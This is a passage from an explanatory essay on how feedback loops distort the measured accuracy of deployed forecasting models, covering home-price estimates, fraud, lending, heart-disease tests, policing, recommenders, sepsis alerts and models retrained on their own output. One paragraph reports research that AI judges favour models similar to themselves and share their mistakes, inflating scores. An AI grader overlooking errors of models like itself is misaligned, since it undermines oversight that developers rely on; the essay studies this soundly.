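The next table continues the calculation and adds Malik and Manzoor's second case, in which the measured variance starts at 2σe². It holds the true error constant.

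| Round | Reliance, starting at 4σe² | Published error | Reliance, starting at 2σe² | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0 | $20,000 | 0 | $14,100 |
| 1 | 0.20 | $16,000 | 0.33 | $9,400 |
| 2 | 0.28 | $14,400 | 0.53 | $6,700 |
| 3 | 0.33 | $13,500 | 0.69 | $4,300 |
| 4 | 0.35 | $12,900 | 0.84 | $2,200 |
| 5 | 0.38 | $12,500 | 0.95 | $700 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | $10,000 | 1.00 | $0 |

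In the first case, reliance settles at 0.5. The published error variance is then σe² and the true error variance is still 3.5σe², so the website understates its error variance by a factor of 3.5 and its typical error by a factor of about 1.9. In the second case, the forecasts start out better than in the first, so people's trust in them keeps growing until everyone follows them completely and the published error falls to zero.

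### Why the dividing value is four

Write K for the measured variance before release, divided by σe². At reliance α the published variance is K(1 − α)²σe². Putting this into the rule for reliance gives

α = 1 / (1 + K(1 − α)²), which rearranges to Kα(1 − α)² = 1 − α.

Full reliance, α = 1, always solves this equation. Any other solution must satisfy Kα(1 − α) = 1. Since α(1 − α) is at most 1/4, at α = 0.5, there is no other solution if K is below 4, and reliance climbs to 1. In a market that starts from no reliance, reliance stops at 0.5 if K is exactly 4. If K is above 4, there are two partial solutions, and reliance settles at the lower one. With K = 5, the partial solutions are 0.28 and 0.72, so reliance settles at 0.28. If an advertising campaign pushed it above 0.72, it would continue to 1.

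K is a ratio of variances, so a value of 4 means that the website's typical error is twice that of the sellers. People can therefore come to trust forecasts completely even when those forecasts start out nearly twice as inaccurate as their own guesses.

This hurts the people who follow the forecasts. In the $20,000 example, sellers who knew the forecast's true error would have given it a weight of 0.22, reducing the typical error of their valuations from $10,000 to about $8,800. At a weight of 0.5, the typical error is about $10,600, worse than if they had never seen the forecast. Sale prices also end up further from what they would have been, typically by $10,000 instead of $7,100.

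Malik and Manzoor find that sellers can still gain overall, because people who agree on a price from the start spend less time and money finding it. In their model, sellers who don't mind risk always do better as reliance rises. Risk-averse sellers can do worse, because at full reliance the price depends on whether the forecast is too high or too low. If sellers understood the loop and based their reliance on the true error, the loop would stop reinforcing itself, but the website's measured error would still be too low whenever reliance was high enough to outweigh the noise.

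### A sign error in the housing model

Malik and Manzoor also claim that reliance increases the forecast's true error. The derivation seems to contain a mistake. With N sales in Q groups, their formula for the true variance at reliance α is

σz²(α) = σrw² + h(Q)σv² + (1 − α)²δσe² Q/N.

The first term is the change in home values since the last sales, and the second comes from features of a home that the forecast ignores. The third is the noise left after averaging the N/Q sales in a group. Only the third term contains α, and it shrinks as α rises because less noisy prices make a better average. Subtracting the value at α = 0 leaves −α(2 − α)δσe² Q/N. The paper's next line has the same expression with a plus sign, and its claim that the true error rises depends on that plus sign.

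The claim might still be correct for another reason. Malik and Manzoor simplified the formula by dropping a factor of 1/(1 − Qα²/N), which is slightly above 1 and could more than make up for the lost noise. But with 25 sales in each group and α = 0.5, including the factor would raise the true variance in the example by less than 1%.

The formula also assumes that the forecast's errors on similar homes are independent, but in this model every home in a group gets the same forecast and so shares part of its error. At full reliance, every home in the group sells at the forecast price. The next forecast is the average of those prices, so it is the same number. If buyers' tastes change, the forecast still doesn't change, and its true error grows while its published error stays at zero. With partial reliance, a shared error carries over to the next round multiplied by α. At 15% reliance, 15% of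 the error is left after one round and about 2% after two.

The measured error still shrinks because of the factor (1 − α)², whether the true error rises, falls or stays the same.

### What the Zillow data show

Malik and Manzoor estimated α with data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Nobody can observe what a home would have sold for without a Zestimate, so they used Zillow's updates to its algorithm. After an update, Zillow sometimes recalculates its past estimates. If a home's original estimate on the listing date was much higher than the recalculated one, the website had probably overvalued the home while it was for sale.

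Homes that Zillow had overvalued, by 7.1% on average, sold for 2.22% more than similar homes that it had undervalued by the same amount. Dividing this difference by the 14.2-point gap in the estimates gives a reliance of roughly 15%. Reliance was about 10% for the most expensive homes and 50% for the cheapest. The comparison covers 2,414 sales and assumes that the updates did not use information about a home that buyers had but the researchers couldn't see.

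Other research on the same three cities suggests that asking prices respond much more strongly to the Zestimate. *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) also used the algorithm updates, and found that a 1% higher Zestimate before listing raises the seller's asking price by 0.733%, or by 0.579% when only the weeks around each update are included. Malik and Manzoor's data imply a response of about 0.1%. Fu and colleagues also found that, for a given asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate raises the final price by a further 0.081%. Both teams conclude that the Zestimate affects prices, but the size of α is far from settled.

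As of July 2025, Zillow reports a median error of 7.01% for off-market homes, measured against their eventual sale prices. If reliance is 15% and the noise shrinks as it does in the housing model, the error without any influence would be 7.01/0.85, or about 8.2%. It would be about 7.8% with 10% reliance and 14% with 50%. These figures apply estimates from three cities in 2019 and early 2020 to the whole country, so they only suggest the possible size of the effect.

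Zillow reports a median error of only 1.83% for homes that are on the market. Much of the difference from off-market homes arises because the estimate for a listed home uses the asking price, which is good evidence of the sale price. But Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the asking price partly reflects the Zestimate from before the listing, so the new estimate partly relies on Zillow's own earlier forecast as if it were new information. Zillow says that Zestimates are "designed to track the market, not drive it", but the evidence from both teams is that they do both to some extent.

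Malik and Manzoor compared Zillow's estimates in the three months before and after a major update in June 2021. The average error against sale prices fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, yet the price ranges that Zillow publishes around its estimates widened from 22.69% to 24.66% of the estimate. Malik and Manzoor suggest that the earlier ranges were too narrow and that the update corrected them.

Malik and Manzoor say that this pattern only makes overconfidence plausible and does not confirm their model. They say the same of their evidence on reliance, which supports the model's assumptions but not its conclusions. The June 2021 figures are also weak evidence because, in the model, the published error is exactly right for recorded sale prices, and the hidden error is relative to the prices homes would have sold for without the forecast. A range that was too narrow for the recorded prices would be an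 ordinary calibration problem, which Zillow could find without knowing about the loop.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether errors spread through the market and persist. They simulated 10,000 similar homes, using the effects they had measured, and raised every estimate by 20% on average. Prices returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks, because only part of the error carries over at each step and because the algorithm averages over many homes.

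They then looked at real prices after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. In the following weeks, homes already on the market sold for unexpectedly high prices in some postcode areas and unexpectedly low prices in others. Asking prices in the first group were 4–5% higher for homes listed between May and August, but from September the difference was no longer statistically significant. The test is indirect because the unexpected prices came from buyers, not from Zillow's algorithm.

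A mistaken estimate can fade within months, which is good for the housing market. The error figure is still too low, because the website makes new mistakes on other homes in the meantime and the factor (1 − α) shrinks each of them in the records.

A study in *Marketing Science* found that Zillow's Zestimate helped both buyers and sellers, with the largest gains in low-income neighbourhoods, even though the estimates are sometimes less accurate there, according to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025). The study used data from Pittsburgh, according to Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market*. A forecast can be useful to the people who rely on it even when its published error understates how far off it is.

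### Training a model on its own altered prices

The housing model describes an average market. In *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, Khritankov (2021) simulated individual sales and retrained a forecasting model on them as they came in. The simulations used a standard set of Boston house prices and two kinds of model, a linear regression and a more flexible one made of many small decision trees.

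1. The model trains on three quarters of an initial batch of homes, which makes up 30% of the data. The remaining quarter of the batch is the test set.
2. The next home comes up for sale. With probability p, called usage, the buyer follows the forecast, and the price is a random draw centred on it. Otherwise the home sells at its original price.
3. The new sale joins the batch and the oldest one drops out.
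4. After a fixed number of sales, such as 20, the model trains again on three quarters of the current batch, and the remaining quarter becomes the new test set.

A second setting, s, controls how closely buyers who use the forecast follow it. The variance of their prices around the forecast is s times the model's current mean squared error. Khritankov calls s "adherence", although a lower value means closer adherence.

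Both models' R² on the test set climbed toward 1.0, the highest possible score. It climbed faster when more people used the forecast and when they followed it more closely. When usage was below 0.5, R² sometimes stayed below 1.0 or even fell, because the random prices added noise to the data. With usage at 0.75, the linear model approached a perfect score when s was below 1.25, but the decision-tree model did so only when s was below 0.5.

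Testing on separate homes did not prevent inflated validation metrics, because the test homes came from the same batch as the training homes, and many of them sold at prices that followed an earlier forecast.

The linear regression started with a lower R² than the decision trees but overtook them after several rounds, probably because a linear model can easily reproduce prices that came from an earlier linear model. A team choosing between the two on current data would then prefer the one that had been worse at predicting the original prices.

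In later work, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, ask where such a process ends up. They study the distribution of the residuals, the differences between outcomes and forecasts. For residuals of a single number, the simplest case of their theory is

f_t(x) = ψ_t f_0(ψ_t x),

where f_0 is the distribution at the start and f_t the distribution after t steps. The number ψ_t says how tightly the process has squeezed the residuals together. If ψ_t is 2, every residual is half its original size, and if it is 0.5, every residual is twice as large. They prove a more general version in which this shape only has to be an upper bound on the distribution. If ψ_t grows without limit, the residuals collapse to zero. If it shrinks toward zero, they spread out without limit.

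They checked the result on 2,000 invented cases with ten features each. In one design, new cases replaced the oldest ones, as in Khritankov's simulation. In the other, the process repeatedly replaced outcomes in the same data, so it could run indefinitely. They examined three settings in detail.

| Usage (p) | Adherence (s) | What people do | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Everyone copies the forecast exactly | Collapse to zero |
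| 0.1 | 0.9 | One in ten uses the forecast, and loosely | Stay about the same |
| 1 | 3 | Everyone uses the forecast, with a wide scatter around it | Spread without limit |

With full usage, the rule for new prices multiplies the variance of the residuals by roughly s each round, so the variance vanishes if s is 0 and roughly triples each round if s is 3. In the middle setting, nine in ten outcomes never change and the rest have almost the usual scatter.

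In the third setting, people who use the forecast end up differing from it by more than the model's normal error, and they scatter even more widely in the next round. It is hard to think of buyers who would act like this, so the exploding errors seem less relevant to real markets than the collapsing ones.

These simulations show that a forecast can score almost perfectly even when the model has learned nothing new about the original prices, but they can't show how often that happens. Veprikov and colleagues used two artificial data sets and three versions of linear regression, and they note that their results depend on those choices. In both projects, the researchers decided how people would respond to the forecast, which is the hardest thing to measure in a real market.

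### When the outcomes themselves bunch together

A model's error can also fall because the outcomes have become more alike. Suppose a clinic forecasts patients' blood-sugar readings, and nurses give extra help to the patients with the highest and lowest forecasts. The help moves those patients' readings closer to the average, which leaves less variation for the model to predict, even though nobody has steered a patient toward a particular forecast.

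Suppose the standard deviation of the readings falls from 10 to 5, and the model's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) falls from 8 to 4.8. The error has improved by 40%, but R² has dropped from 1 − 64/100 = 0.36 to 1 − 23/25 ≈ 0.08. Forecasting the average reading for every patient would have given a typical error of 10 before and 5 now, a 50% improvement without any model. The model used to be clearly better than that simple forecast and is now barely better.

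Reliance on a forecast can reduce error by the same amount but have the opposite effect on R². With α = 0.4, the recorded error is again 4.8 (0.6 × 8). If there is no noise and the forecast's errors are unrelated to the forecast itself, the figures compare as follows.

| | At the start | People follow the forecast (α = 0.4) | Treatment narrows the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of outcomes | 10 | 7.7 | 5 |
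| Typical error | 8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| R² | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

An analyst who looks only at the error would see identical improvements. If the error and R² both fall, the spread of the outcomes must have narrowed, because R² depends only on the error and the spread. But the analyst still wouldn't know why it narrowed, since the clinic might have started seeing a different mix of patients, or the laboratory might have bought a more precise device.

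The two effects can happen together, as in the housing model, where sale prices move toward the forecast and also become less noisy. A narrower range of outcomes may be the purpose of the forecasts. In the clinic, patients with dangerous readings got better, a benefit that neither the improved error nor the worse R² measures.

### If everyone follows the price, is it the value?

Many people would say that a home is worth whatever someone pays for it. By that definition, if the whole market follows the estimate and the home sells for $440,000, its value is $440,000 and the estimate was right.

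This is a fair point if the website's only aim is to predict sale prices. The published error is then accurate, because it measures how close the forecasts came to the prices people paid. Malik and Manzoor's model doesn't need a deeper notion of value either. They define a home's value, v, as the average price it would fetch if it could be sold thousands of times without a forecast. Calling v "the price without the forecast" instead would leave the algebra unchanged.

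When sellers rely fully on the estimate, its published error no longer helps anyone judge the forecast. An estimate of $380,000 would have come true, and so would one of $500,000, so every possible forecast gets a perfect score. Sellers in the model still treat the published error as a reason to trust the estimate over their own judgement.

The difference also matters if people stop following the price estimates. Malik and Manzoor argue that a systematic error won't last forever. If the estimates for one kind of home in one neighbourhood stay too high, sellers will eventually struggle to find buyers, and people will stop trusting the estimates. Someone who paid $440,000 for a home may then be able to sell it for only $400,000. They think experts could spot a local error lasting one to three years by comparing similar neighbourhoods, though they add that managers of mortgage securities failed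 to notice the housing bubble of 2004–06.

The objection is strongest where prices depend mostly on other people's opinions, as with paintings. Homes have rents and building costs, which limit how far an estimate can move the price. But once a market has used forecasts for years, it becomes harder to define what a price would have been without them. A seller who ignores the Zestimate will still look at what the neighbours' homes sold for, and Zestimates may have influenced those prices.

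Many other forecasts have a definite no-model outcome. Suppose a manager forecasts that a repair will take three hours when it would otherwise have taken two, and the workers pace themselves to fill the time. The recorded error is zero, but the company has paid for an extra hour of work.

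## Records that cover only the cases a model picked, or repeat its answer

A fraud model influences which payments someone investigates, and so which frauds the bank finds. Unlike the manager's forecast, which changed how long the repair took, it usually doesn't affect the outcome itself, because a payment is fraudulent or honest before the model scores it.

### Fraud that nobody looks for

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. Its model flags 100 payments, and investigators check them all and find that 60 are fraudulent. Nobody checks the other 9,900, so the bank records them all as honest, although 40 are fraudulent.

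The bank then retrains the model on these records, which count the 40 missed frauds as honest payments, so the new model learns not to flag similar payments. In the next 10,000 payments, which again include 100 frauds, it flags only 50, and 45 of those are fraudulent.

| | First model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 60 | 45 |
| Frauds missed | 40 | 55 |
| Honest payments flagged | 40 | 5 |
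| Precision | 60% | 90% |
| Recall, recorded | 100% | 100% |
| Recall, true | 60% | 45% |
| Accuracy, recorded | 99.6% | 99.95% |
| Accuracy, true | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Fraud rate, recorded | 0.60% | 0.45% |
| Fraud rate, true | 1% | 1% |

The recorded recall, accuracy and fraud rate are wrong. Recorded recall would be 100% for any model that caught at least one fraud, because the bank knows only about the frauds its model flagged.

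The precision figures are correct, since investigators checked every flagged payment, but the rise from 60% to 90% isn't progress against fraud. Precision rose because the retrained model flagged only the more obvious cases. The small rise in true accuracy is also misleading, because accuracy counts all errors equally, and the retrained model raised 35 fewer false alarms but missed 15 more frauds. It would be the better model if a missed fraud cost less than about 2.3 times as much as a false alarm. The bank can't make that comparison, because its records contain no missed frauds in either round.

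Real banks hear about some of the frauds their models miss. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes a system in which investigators can check only some of the alerts, and the bank learns of fraud in unflagged payments when customers report it, sometimes days later. Some customers rarely look at their statements. If customers reported two in five of the missed frauds, recorded recall would be 79% for the first model and 67% for the retrained one. Both figures would still be too high, but the bank would see that recall had fallen.

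### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and illustrated it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them, so the recorded outcomes come from a group that judges picked. Judges may also act on information missing from the file, and then two defendants with identical files can differ in ways that an analyst can't correct for. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that high stakes make the problem harder, because people are reluctant to let an unproven system decide cases to test it.

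Lending has the same problem, because a bank can measure its forecast error only on applicants it didn't refuse. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) writes this error as E[(Y − μ(X))² | Z = 1], where Y is the outcome, μ(X) is the forecast, and Z = 1 means the bank granted the loan. The bank wants the average over all applicants, E[(Y − μ(X))²].

If the bank with the ten loans had refused its five flagged applicants instead of charging some of them more, its records would cover only borrowers 6 to 10.

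| | All ten applicants | The five accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 50% | 20% |
| Default rate | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.875 | 1.0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.17 | 0.125 |

The model has a perfect AUC on the accepted loans, and its average prediction matches their default rate. It overestimated the risk of default only among applicants the bank refused, two of whom would have repaid.

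Selection can also make a model look worse. If the bank refused only applicants with a predicted risk of 70% or more, its records would cover borrowers 5 to 10, and the AUC would be 0.80. The most obvious defaulters would be missing, and the remaining applicants would be harder to tell apart.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, measured the effect at Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some that it would normally have refused. Of those borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had accepted in the usual way. Monedo historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. If the random sample was representative, between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have fallen that far behind, so its usual selection was screening out riskier applicants.

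The same selection made the company's scoring model hard to evaluate. On the random sample, a model trained on accepted loans had an AUC of about 0.80. Kozodoi and colleagues' estimates of that AUC from accepted loans alone were typically off by 0.12, and they describe such estimates as too optimistic. Giving more weight to accepted borrowers who resembled the wider pool of applicants did not improve the AUC estimates, and weighting can't supply examples of people the lender never accepts.

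In one simulation, a lender repeatedly accepted the applicants with the lowest predicted risk, saw who repaid, and retrained its model on all the accepted loans so far. After 500 rounds, testing the model on accepted loans gave an estimated default rate of about 1% among newly approved borrowers, but the true rate was 21%.

More records of the same kind would not show how a model performs on the cases left out. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example that can be restated in terms of loans. A lender's applicants all look identical on paper. It accepts a quarter of them, and half of those it accepts default. One model predicts that everyone will default, and another that nobody will, so each is wrong about half of the recorded loans. If every refused applicant would have repaid, the first model is wrong about 87.5% of all applicants and the second about 12.5%. If every refused applicant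 would have defaulted, the two figures swap. The lender's records are the same in both cases, however many loans it makes.

An analyst can narrow the range only by adding an assumption about the refused applicants. Mansouri assumes a limit on how far their odds of default may differ from those of accepted applicants with the same file. If the odds can differ by at most a factor of two, between a third and two thirds of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and each model's overall error is between 37.5% and 62.5%. An analyst can't check the factor of two against the records. At LendingClub, an American online lender, the outcome is known for only 53,367 of 390,644 applications in 2012, the ones that became loans.

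Retraining on accepted cases can also make a model less accurate when its predictions don't affect anyone's behaviour. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, using an example in which every applicant would repay. A feature x is −1 for nine in ten applicants and +1 for the rest. The model predicts a repayment chance of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ is its only adjustable number and can't be negative. The lender accepts anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%.

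1. With any θ above zero, the lender accepts only the applicants with x = +1.
2. All of them repay, so retraining raises θ to make the model more confident about them.
3. Raising θ also lowers the predicted chance for applicants with x = −1, and no record contradicts this.

If θ can go as high as 3, the model ends up giving accepted applicants a 95% chance of repaying and refused applicants a 5% chance. Every recorded prediction is right, but the model is wrong about 90% of applicants. The example is artificial, because a model whose only parameter is θ cannot predict that everybody repays, but it shows that refused applicants' repayments can be missing from every round of training.

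### Heart disease in untested patients

Doctors also create selective labels when they give only some patients the test that settles a diagnosis. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models for detecting acute heart disease from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They trained three models on emergency patients who later had cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would receive a stent or bypass within ten days, with AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770.

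Schubert and colleagues also tested the models on the hospital's records of 65,854 emergency visits in which the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They compared the models' predictions with major heart events and deaths in the following 30 days. The AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than random guessing.

Their explanation depends on why doctors test people with a normal ECG. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG, and 100 of them have heart disease that doesn't show on an ECG. Most of those 100 have chest pain or a worrying blood result, so doctors test 80 of them, along with 100 of the 900 healthy patients. Heart disease is then present in 80 of the 180 tested patients (44%) and 20 of the 820 untested patients (2%). Suppose doctors also test nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG, and 35% of those patients have heart disease. A model trained on tested patients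 will learn that a normal ECG is the more dangerous sign, which is wrong for patients who weren't tested.

Schubert and colleagues tested this explanation with models trained at a hospital in Chongqing, China, each on a different kind of heart disease. Fully blocked arteries often show clearly on an ECG, while the ECG can be normal in unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but shows no measurable damage.

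| What the model learned to predict | AUC for stent or bypass, catheterised patients | AUC for heart events or death, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (best of the three models) | 0.770 | 0.478 |
| Blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of unstable-angina scores had a heart event or died, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth. The two columns use different outcomes, which probably explains some of the drop in the top row, but it can't explain all of it, because the blocked-artery model predicted the same events in the same patients reasonably well. A hospital that chose between the top two models by their performance on catheterised patients would pick the one that fails on untested patients.

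Doctors, not a model, chose which patients to test in this study, so it is evidence about selective labels and not about a feedback loop. A loop would form if the hospital used such a model to make that choice.

### Police patrols

Police record more crime in the places they patrol, because they are there to see it. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated what happens when a model chooses those places. They gave Oakland's crime records to PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities used, and compared its choices with where public health data suggested drug users lived. As crimes found by the simulated patrols entered the records, the program kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

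Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this with an urn of coloured balls.

1. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in area A and a black ball for each one in area B.
2. Each day the force draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds a ball of that colour. The other area gains nothing.

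When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and the starting mix determines how likely each value is. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the force may end up sending nine patrols in ten to one of two areas with the same crime rate.

When the rates differ even slightly, the urn eventually fills with one colour. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the model ends up sending the officer to B every day. B has 52% of the crime in the two areas, but nearly every newly recorded crime is in B, where the model predicted it. A police force that scored the model on those records would think it was almost perfect.

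B's share can take a very long time to grow, because each ball in B attracts new balls only 10% faster than each ball in A. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, if each area began with 100 recorded crimes, police would have to record about three trillion more before B's share reached 90%. The share grows much faster if the gap in crime rates is large or the model drops old records.

Ensign and colleagues simulated a version with forgetting, in which each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They used Lum and Isaac's data for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. One had 609 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day, and the other had 379 and 2.82. If police were assigned in proportion to estimated drug crime, 56.7% would go to the first area. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved toward sending all of them there.

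Including crimes that residents report reduces the problem, because those records don't depend on patrols. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives a long-run share of about 60% for the first area, fairly close to the correct 56.7%. This result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated a year of PredPol's prediction method 300 times, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of records. The patrol shares varied widely from run to run. When the researchers discarded some of the discovered crimes, dropping more in the areas that police visited most, the shares fluctuated around the correct value. Both policing studies are simulations with estimated crime rates, so they show how a feedback loop could develop but not how far one has developed in any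 real police force.

### Recommendations scored on their own clicks

A film website records what its users watch, and its recommendations influence what they watch. Suppose a user would enjoy two films equally, but the site recommended only one, and the user watched it. A new recommender tested on that record scores a hit if it suggests the same film and a miss if it suggests the other.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, argue that such tests therefore favour recommenders similar to the one the site used when it collected the data. Their example is MovieLens, a public data set that researchers often use for testing. It comes from a site that recommends films by finding patterns in other users' tastes, so methods of that kind probably do better on it. They didn't measure the size of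 this advantage.

Their simulations examined the effects of retraining. In each one, 100 users chose from a growing catalogue, based partly on their own tastes and partly on the order in which the system listed the items. When the system trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike for a while. When it retrained at every step, every method except random recommendation made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations would have, without making the users better off. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'.

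*Simulation as Experiment* (2021) found that this result depends partly on how Chaney and colleagues measured similarity. They compared each user with the person the recommender rated most similar, and those ratings changed each time it retrained. Pairing users by their true preferences gave quite different results. The recommenders being evaluated had therefore partly determined the original measure. However, Chaney and colleagues also found more similarity among randomly paired users, a comparison that doesn't depend on the recommender's ratings.

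In *Emergent instabilities in algorithmic feedback loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2022) simulated a recommender that learned from choices it had influenced. It made mistaken recommendations, and the same item could be popular in one run and obscure in another. If real sites behave like this, some of the popularity in their records is due to chance, and a model can score well by predicting that popularity.

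### Labels that copy the prediction

In the fraud example, the bank checked the payments that its model flagged, but if the person checking a case trusts the model, the label may just repeat the prediction. Adam and colleagues studied this problem in medicine in two papers, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020) and *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their set-up, a clinician who trusts a wrong alert records it as true, and the model later trains on that record. According to Gower-Winter and Krempl's summary in *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), the model's false-positive rate rises as it retrains if clinicians rely on it too heavily.

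As a simplified example, suppose a hospital's model screens 1,000 patients for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and 100 of them have it. The model correctly flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 patients without sepsis. Clinicians record some share, r, of the wrong alerts as sepsis.

After retraining, the model flags patients like the ones whom clinicians wrongly recorded as having sepsis. It also wrongly flags its usual 10% of the remaining healthy patients. If f is the share of healthy patients that it wrongly flags in one round, the share in the next round is

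rf + 0.1(1 − rf).

| Round | Wrong alerts, r = 1/3 | Precision, true and recorded | Wrong alerts, r = 1 | Precision, true and recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50%, 67% | 90 | 50%, 100% |
| 2 | 117 | 43%, 62% | 171 | 34%, 100% |
| 3 | 125 | 42%, 61% | 244 | 27%, 100% |
| Eventually | 129 | 41%, 61% | 900 | 9%, 100% |

If clinicians accept every alert, the model ends up flagging every healthy patient, and the records still show perfect precision. If they accept a third of the wrong alerts, the model eventually stops getting worse, and the recorded precision falls a little but remains about 20 points too high. Wrongly labeled patients have the same outcome as they would have had without the model, unless the label leads to treatment. Because only the label is wrong, an independent test would reveal the errors. A bank can't use a similar check to identify borrowers who defaulted because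 of a high interest rate, because those defaults really happened.

Professional annotators can also be swayed by a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks, where more than one answer can be reasonable. Annotators who saw a language model's suggested label before choosing their own worked no faster but felt more confident, and they followed the suggestions often enough to change the overall mix of labels. Language models scored higher when evaluated against those labels. The measured agreement between people and models was therefore partly the result of people having seen the models' answers. The experiment doesn't show that the annotators were wrong, since a suggested label may be defensible on a subjective task.

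Developers also use language models, instead of people, to grade other models. Suppose a model gets 20 answers out of 100 wrong, and the grader would make the same mistake on 10 of them. The grader marks those 10 as correct and reports a score of 90 instead of 80. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike. If that trend continues, scores from AI judges could rise partly because the judges and the models they grade make more of the same mistakes.

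### Models trained on their own output

A model can also supply its own training data. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) gave an image classifier 5,000 labelled pictures, then had it relabel them and trained it on its own labels for up to 25 rounds. Its accuracy peaked early and then declined.

Zhang did something similar with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In each generation, the model trained on text that the previous generation had written. Zhang tracked perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, and entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its predictions. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that the model is in effect choosing among at each step. Raising e to the power of the entropy puts it on the same scale, as in the last column.

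| Generation | Perplexity on validation text | Entropy | Number of words the model is choosing among, by its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 32 |
| 1 | 25.7 | 3.07 | 22 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 2.64 | 14 |
| 3 | 25.2 | 2.12 | 8 |
| 4 | 50.1 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 208.0 | 0.78 | 2.2 |

For two generations the validation score improved while the model's predictions narrowed. By the tenth, the model was very confident and usually wrong.

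The validation text was almost certainly the original Wikipedia text, though Zhang doesn't say so outright. The tenth-generation model had a perplexity of 208 on it, so the text was very different from what the model would write. On text from a model like itself, its perplexity would be somewhere near 2.

This failure differs from those of the fraud and sepsis models, whose labels were wrong or missing. Here the validation data were sound, but common words and phrases dominate the average score, so a model can stop producing rarer ones with little effect on its perplexity at first.

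The early improvement may also have come from real text in the training data. In a companion experiment with simple children's stories, Zhang raised the share of model-written text in steps, from none to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% in the fourth generation. If GPT-2 followed the same schedule, its first two rounds of retraining still used at least half real text. Its perplexity doubled in the fourth generation, when the real text would have run out. Keeping 10% real text in the training data held perplexity near 30 throughout.

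Zhang proposes falling entropy as an early warning. In five runs of the story experiment, entropy typically fell below half its starting value in the fourth generation, and perplexity passed five times its lowest value in the sixth. Much of that two-generation lead comes from setting the perplexity threshold so high. With GPT-2, perplexity began to rise in the third generation, before entropy had halved. Falling entropy can also mean that a model is learning to predict better and becoming more confident. When Zhang adjusted the amount of model-written text to keep GPT-2 stable, entropy still fell from 3.48 to about 2.5 while perplexity improved to about 20.

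A team with a fixed set of real text would notice the collapse by the fourth generation, but a team that refreshed its validation set from the internet might not, if much of that text came from similar models. As the models' writing became narrower, it would be easier for them to predict, so their scores would look better.

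## Prevented outcomes and what retraining learns from them

In most of the examples so far, a model's mistakes were missing from the records. Records can also count a correct warning as a mistake. For example, if a pupil flagged as likely to drop out gets help that works, the warning is recorded as a false alarm.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts which ward patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid. When the treatment works, blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Medical researchers use the term "confounding medical interventions" for actions that clinicians take because of a prediction and that change the outcome used to score it.

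### Correct warnings that count as false alarms

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 ward patients, 100 would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. A model flags 150 patients, including 75 of those 100, and doctors treat everyone it flags. Only the treatment's effectiveness differs between the columns of the table.

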